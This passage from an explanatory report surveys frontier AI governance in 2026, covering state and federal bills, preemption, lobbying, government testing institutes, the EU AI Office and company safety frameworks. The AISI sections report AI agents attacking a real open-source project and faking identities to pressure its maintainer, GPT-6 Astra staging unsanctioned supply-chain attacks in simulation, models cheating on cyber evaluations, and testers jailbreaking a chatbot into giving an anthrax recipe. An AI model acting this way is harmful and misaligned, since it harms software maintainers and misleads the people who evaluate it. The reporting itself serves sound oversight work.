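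The same small group of people often moves between these jobs. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's expert group, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. These moves bring rare expertise where it is needed, but they also mean that some people who shaped California's policy now work for companies it regulates.

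New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban, applied the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law is still stricter in some ways, since developers must report incidents within 72 hours and will be overseen by a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

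### Is implementation the bottleneck?

80,000 Hours argues that implementation, which includes getting the details right, dealing with rival agencies and drafting language that holds up, is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas. It gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions. Illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

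SB 53 partly supports this view. SB 1047 already included the idea that companies should report dangerous incidents, but whether officials will hear about a case like Mythos 5 depends on how the law defines such an incident. Enforcement has a similar weakness. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that companies must keep their own commitments, but the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

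However, the biggest setback was a veto, which better administration would not have prevented. The experts' report helped to end the deadlock by giving Wiener a new approach that the governor had asked for. The yearly audits were well developed, with a start date chosen for practical reasons, but they were cut before the law reached any agency. The obstacle in 2024 and 2025 was mostly a lack of political agreement. Implementation has since become the main problem, although the law has been in force for less than a year and apparently no public enforcement case has tested it.

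### Three proposals in Congress

Federal law could go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
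| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Main requirement | Independent organisations verify models, with no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards before internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
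| State law | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force |
| Status | Summary published on November 19 | Announced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a rule that would closely fit the 2026 break-ins. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. These powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

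None of the three is close to becoming law. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again, though their staff can reuse the text. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, already borrowed from California's SB 53. The House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk by the same thresholds, harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

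A federal testing system would face California's staffing problem on a larger scale. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The SAFE AI Act provides for government testing.

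### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to use it to block them. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senate rules restrict what such a bill may contain, so committee staff rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

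In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order alone can't do this, but agencies can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress.

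Congress remains the main threat to the state laws. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It could have displaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose narrower preemption clause would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*.

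In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. All three December proposals instead leave stronger state laws alone, a large change that may lose them votes. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although the two are still talking and it is not clear that preemption is the reason.

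Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling one product nationwide should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state rules to be costly, confusing and self-defeating. Developers also train a model once for all their customers, so a strict rule in one state can in practice bind the whole country, including people who had no vote on it.

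Opponents reply that Congress would remove protections without replacing them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said of the June draft that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reported. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

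The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is small so far. The California and New York laws share most of their definitions and put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can send a similar report to California the same day. The patchwork argument is stronger against the many state laws on particular uses of AI, which also affect small businesses. It would become stronger for frontier models if states set conflicting technical standards. A federal law could deal with those standards by setting a minimum and overriding only state rules that conflict with it.

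### Lobbying and election money

AI companies try to influence bills long before a vote. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies write bills partly because a ready-made draft saves an overworked aide weeks of work. An aide who understands AI can notice if the definitions in a draft exempt the company that wrote it.

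Direct lobbying is cheap for companies of this size. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Much more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

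These are early pledges, and the final totals for the 2026 elections may be quite different. But they show legislators that an AI bill can hurt their own careers. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. Transformer expects AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what the two sides spent in 2026.

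## What do government testing institutes and regulators do?

The main AI bills before Congress depend on someone being able to test frontier models competently. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI already run such tests, but no law in either country requires developers to take part. The European AI Office does have legal powers, and since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines against developers.

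### How an institute tests a model

Testing starts with an access agreement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. According to a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), developers give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive their usual terms of service so that testers can attack the models' safeguards. CAISI shares its results with them confidentially. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May. AISI also gets models before release, but its researchers don't learn how companies train them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

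Each institute chooses which risks to look for. AISI studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and whether models can manipulate people, copy themselves or evade oversight. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It chairs a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, which have expertise that a small institute lacks.

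A model's first score often understates its ability, so testers turn off its safeguards, give it better tools and let it use more computing power. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Scores can also be too high because models cheat. That same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent might, for example, find the answer to a hacking exercise somewhere on the test system instead of breaking into the target.

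Institutes test a model's safeguards separately, with the safeguards left on. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused their questions at first, but gave them a detailed recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT.

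Experts then have to interpret the results. They read long transcripts to see whether a model solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. For weapons, they also need to know how much more a person could do with the model than without it, which specialists call uplift. According to NIST, CAISI published draft guidance on measuring uplift in November 2026 and is accepting public comments until February 22, 2027.

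Finally, the institute reports its findings. It tells the developer about the flaws, and the developer tries to fix them and tells the testers what it changed. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's interim director Adam Beaumont (2025), says that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. It also describes briefings and crisis exercises for national security officials and other parts of government. AISI shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies, so its public reports cover only part of its work.

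### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how testers choose a test and what they can learn from it. In late July 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI then wanted to find out, without putting anyone at risk again, whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same.

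AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test done before the model's release. The testers asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation in which other language models simulated the entire setting, so no action affected the real world. They also turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and it too created fake identities. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, because a simulated internet may not fool a capable model, as Anthropic had already found, and the public version has filters that this test left out. OpenAI still learned that its new model was worse than its predecessors in a way that had just caused real incidents.

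AISI also measured how well the model can hack. Testers use cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model must break into. In spring 2026, AISI was using a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. A newer range, Zero Energy, is harder because its designers left no deliberate way in and put the network through a security review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, covers both Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, again with safeguards off. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy.

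AISI could not have blocked the release, whatever it found. Its influence depends on whether OpenAI and the British government act on the results.

### AISI and CAISI compared

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI gets £66 million a year, or about $88 million. CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year, of which $10 million came from Congress and the rest from a federal technology fund's loan that covered only 2025 and 2026. AISI's budget is 5.9 times as large if the loan is counted, which matches the reported figure, and nearly nine times as large if it isn't.

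The staff figure is harder to check because CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Based on the cost estimates below, CAISI's budget would pay for roughly 33 people, which fits Transformer's claim.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan in 2026 |
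| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Probably about 33 in 2026 |
| Top ordinary salary | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

AISI also seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. After AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April, the technology secretary said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

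Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But CAISI shares its results confidentially, so it may have found flaws that the companies did not credit to it.

### What would a fully staffed CAISI cost?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to carry out a limited version of its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and $84 million a year for the full version. With the smaller budget, it could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models. With the larger one, it could test more often, work with intelligence agencies and help industry respond to incidents.

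Most of the money would go on people. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. NIST's internal operations cost about 1.78 times what it spends on salaries, so IFP multiplies the salary by 1.8 and gets about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for other overhead. On top of that total, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The full cost per employee is therefore

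$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

Dividing each budget by this number gives a rough headcount:

| Budget | What it represents | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress alone | 22 |
| $15 million | Money available in 2026 | 33 |
| $26 million | Limited CAISI | 57 |
| $84 million | Full CAISI | 185 |

IFP's list of tasks leads to a similar estimate. Its four programmes cost $52 million in total, enough for about 149 people at $350,000 each. Adding one support worker for every six people would bring the total to 173 and the cost to about $79 million, slightly below IFP's upper estimate of $84 million. The flat salary is a simplification, as IFP acknowledges, because it is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

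Congress is considering much less. H.R. 9363, a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, enough for about 44 people. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer reports that a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. The White House requested $27 million, which is close to IFP's limited version, but officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos.

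Money would only partly solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". AISI already relies on people willing to earn less, and many of its staff turned down pay packages worth millions.

### How the White House sidelined CAISI

CAISI's troubles in 2026 were mostly political. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without explanation.

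On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies work similar to CAISI's. It told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order.

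Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA has an important role in protecting American systems, but asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers benefit from CAISI's findings and that its reports on DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

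The administration had a plausible security reason for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. That reason does not explain why CAISI had so little influence inside the government. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the June export-control order took them offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which officials close to the president influenced more.

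CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. It is officially industry's main government contact for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks and assesses foreign models. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

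CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models but not of new American ones, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was too broad when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released in July, judged that Chinese model about as capable overall as an American one from six months earlier. CAISI and AISI also published a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3, and CAISI has issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The last assessment of a new American model in NIST's list of publications seems to be a joint test with Britain from 2024, so the pause in these assessments may have prevented new reports more than it ended an established practice.

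The centre still has no permanent director. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now also acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the public would struggle to notice altered findings while the reports on American models remain secret. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

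### How AISI lost access to new models

Although AISI is better funded, its access to new models still depends on American companies and the US government. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

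A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy" for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted American systems to be secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The second reason makes some sense for models that can find unknown security flaws, but AISI's earlier tests had helped the companies fix such models' safeguards.

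The restriction did not last long. AISI published its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra on September 28, and by October 11 the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). During those weeks, Britain depended on a foreign government for access to the most important models and had no legal right to insist on it.

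### The European AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work.

All such companies must meet basic duties, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can add models trained with less computation, and a company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk.

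Developers of these models have four main duties under the Act. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by red teaming;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what "without undue delay" means, so a Code of Practice fills in these details. The AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024, and 13 independent experts led it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on the drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. After three drafts, the Commission published the final Code in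 July 2025, about two months late.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore be more likely to count as a reportable incident than under California's SB 53, which has a narrower definition.

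Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines on model developers until August 2, 2026. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would help signatories comply and would not treat incomplete compliance as a broken commitment. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

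The work now resembles that of other regulators. Staff read safety frameworks and model reports, look for gaps and ask companies for missing documents. If a company's response is inadequate, or if an independent scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including the source code. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

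Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before staff had examined it. There has also been pressure to weaken or delay the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, partly because technical standards were late. The proposal kept the dates for general-purpose models but would have given the AI Office's existing experts more AI products to supervise.

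### Goodwill or legal force?

A voluntary institute can learn things a regulator may struggle to find out. Companies switch off safeguards for AISI and discuss unfixed flaws with its staff, partly because the results can't lead to a fine. A company has good reason to let its lawyers answer when the AI Office asks similar questions. Voluntary testing can also start as soon as a government finds the right people, and AISI was testing unreleased models within months of its launch.

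But goodwill is least reliable when a test might produce bad news. A developer with a worrying model can give testers less time or no access. Britain could reduce this risk by making pre-release testing a condition of selling a model there. That would not have fully solved September's problem, because companies caught between the two governments could have released their models later in Britain.

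The EU is short of expertise. McAleese's 2025 count found 50 full-time equivalents at the AI Office, about half of AISI's technical staff. The Commission pays on fixed scales and normally hires only EU citizens. By contrast, the head of AISI's red team is an American who could have worked in San Francisco. The AI Office can hire outside evaluators, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with safety. This helps, but its own staff still have to judge whether a contractor's test or a company's excuse is valid.

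Events in 2026 suggest that an expert institute without legal power has influence only while politicians want to listen. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but had little effect on the biggest decisions. AISI has no more legal power but has had much more support from its government. It is too early to say whether the EU's powers will work better, because the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months.

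For fairly little money, a country could have both legal access to AI models and staff skilled enough to test them. Even IFP's full version of CAISI would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter jet. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish, but developers could still refuse it access. The SAFE AI Act would remove that choice by putting government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would need to understand the models nearly as well as the people who build them.

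## What do governance staff inside AI companies do?

In the United States, Britain and the EU, the company that trained a frontier model decides whether to release it. Governance staff prepare that decision and defend it afterwards. At a large developer, different people write the safety framework, publish the evidence, keep the company within the law, lobby legislators and brief the directors, and their aims sometimes conflict.

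### The jobs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves training and release decisions, and checks that major contracts are consistent with it. The officer also ensures the work has enough resources, handles reports that colleagues have broken the rules, and decides what unclear passages mean.

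Much of the work is careful checking. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year. Staff finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which could have made the model look less capable than it was. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

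Other staff write the documents that outsiders read. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests on it. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues that the benefits of all its public models and some internal ones justify their risks. Specialists draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long. It bases its case on eight numbered claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

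Compliance lawyers work from different definitions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the policy and addresses the numerical definition in California's SB 53 in a separate document. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older safety framework still governs its most serious risks and includes practices that no law requires.

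Public policy teams deal with governments. Anthropic promises to guide this work by its recommendations for the whole industry, which it thinks would probably be best carried out by having third parties judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough. Outsiders can therefore check the company's lobbying against those recommendations. When Transformer criticised the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October for being weak, part of the question was whether the policy team was asking for less than the safety team recommends.

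Governance staff also keep the directors informed. At Anthropic, the board gets each risk report, the internal criticism of it, and quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy. Directors have other jobs and rely heavily on these papers, so a writer who buries an awkward result can do real damage.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic harm.

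The CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and members who recently earned PhDs from top universities.

Staff then have to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. No single test is enough, so they combine automated tests, trials with human participants and expert opinion. Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to warn staff if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. Staff need this early warning because further training or better tools can improve a model between assessments.

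The company must apply safeguards once a model passes the threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It exempts some trusted users from them, pays people who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. All three frameworks in the table allow the argument that a rival's product is already just as dangerous.

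| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
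| Levels | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for each other danger | "High" and "Critical" | "Tracked" for significant harm, "Critical" for severe harm |
| What a dangerous model needs | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | An assessment of the remaining risk, plus a full safety case at Critical |
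| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| If rivals are less careful | Can proceed on that argument, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if it plays a major role | Can adjust its requirements | Can count it as a reason why its own release adds little risk |

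Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the vaguest about who decides. Its section on governance structure is three sentences long and names no person or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of it, calls that section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. An employee who disagreed with a release would learn little from the framework about whom to persuade.

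OpenAI applied its framework in public in August 2026, when it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests and expert opinion. This standard is cautious because staff do not have to prove that a model is dangerous before they act, but it also makes the result depend on how thoroughly they investigate.

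### Promises that changed

Companies write their own frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone.

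Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise is essentially the race model. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence policy. The argument is reasonable, but by Anthropic's own account this situation had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise, so keeping the promise had not yet put it at a disadvantage.

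Anthropic still promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that could automate AI research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the policy depends on trust, since the company can change it at any time.

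Other parts became stronger. Version 3.0 introduced the risk reports, and in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed its promise to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

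In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation as a risk the framework must cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old framework had set a critical threshold for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Google's framework still includes harmful manipulation, though Google labels that threshold exploratory.

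The same revision let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). But it also gave much more attention to misaligned models used inside the company. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed that addition but criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

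Google's version 3.1 mostly added protections. Google DeepMind (2025) says it introduced tracked levels to address less extreme risks too. One level applies when Google can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control.

A framework can omit any promise to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison that predates Anthropic's rewrite, found accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight.

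### Two decisions about weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and treated it as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company based this judgment largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5's results on the biological and chemical tests differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. It also shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to replace a scarce expert.

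The comparison is sensible, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty". METR's (2026) outside testing of Opus 5.5 did not reduce this uncertainty, because it covered whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it could help with weapons.

Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, and Anthropic again decided that its model had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people worked with the model for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. These were presumably safe substitutes for weapons work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

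- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, thought they could not have finished in time without it.
- No submission has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

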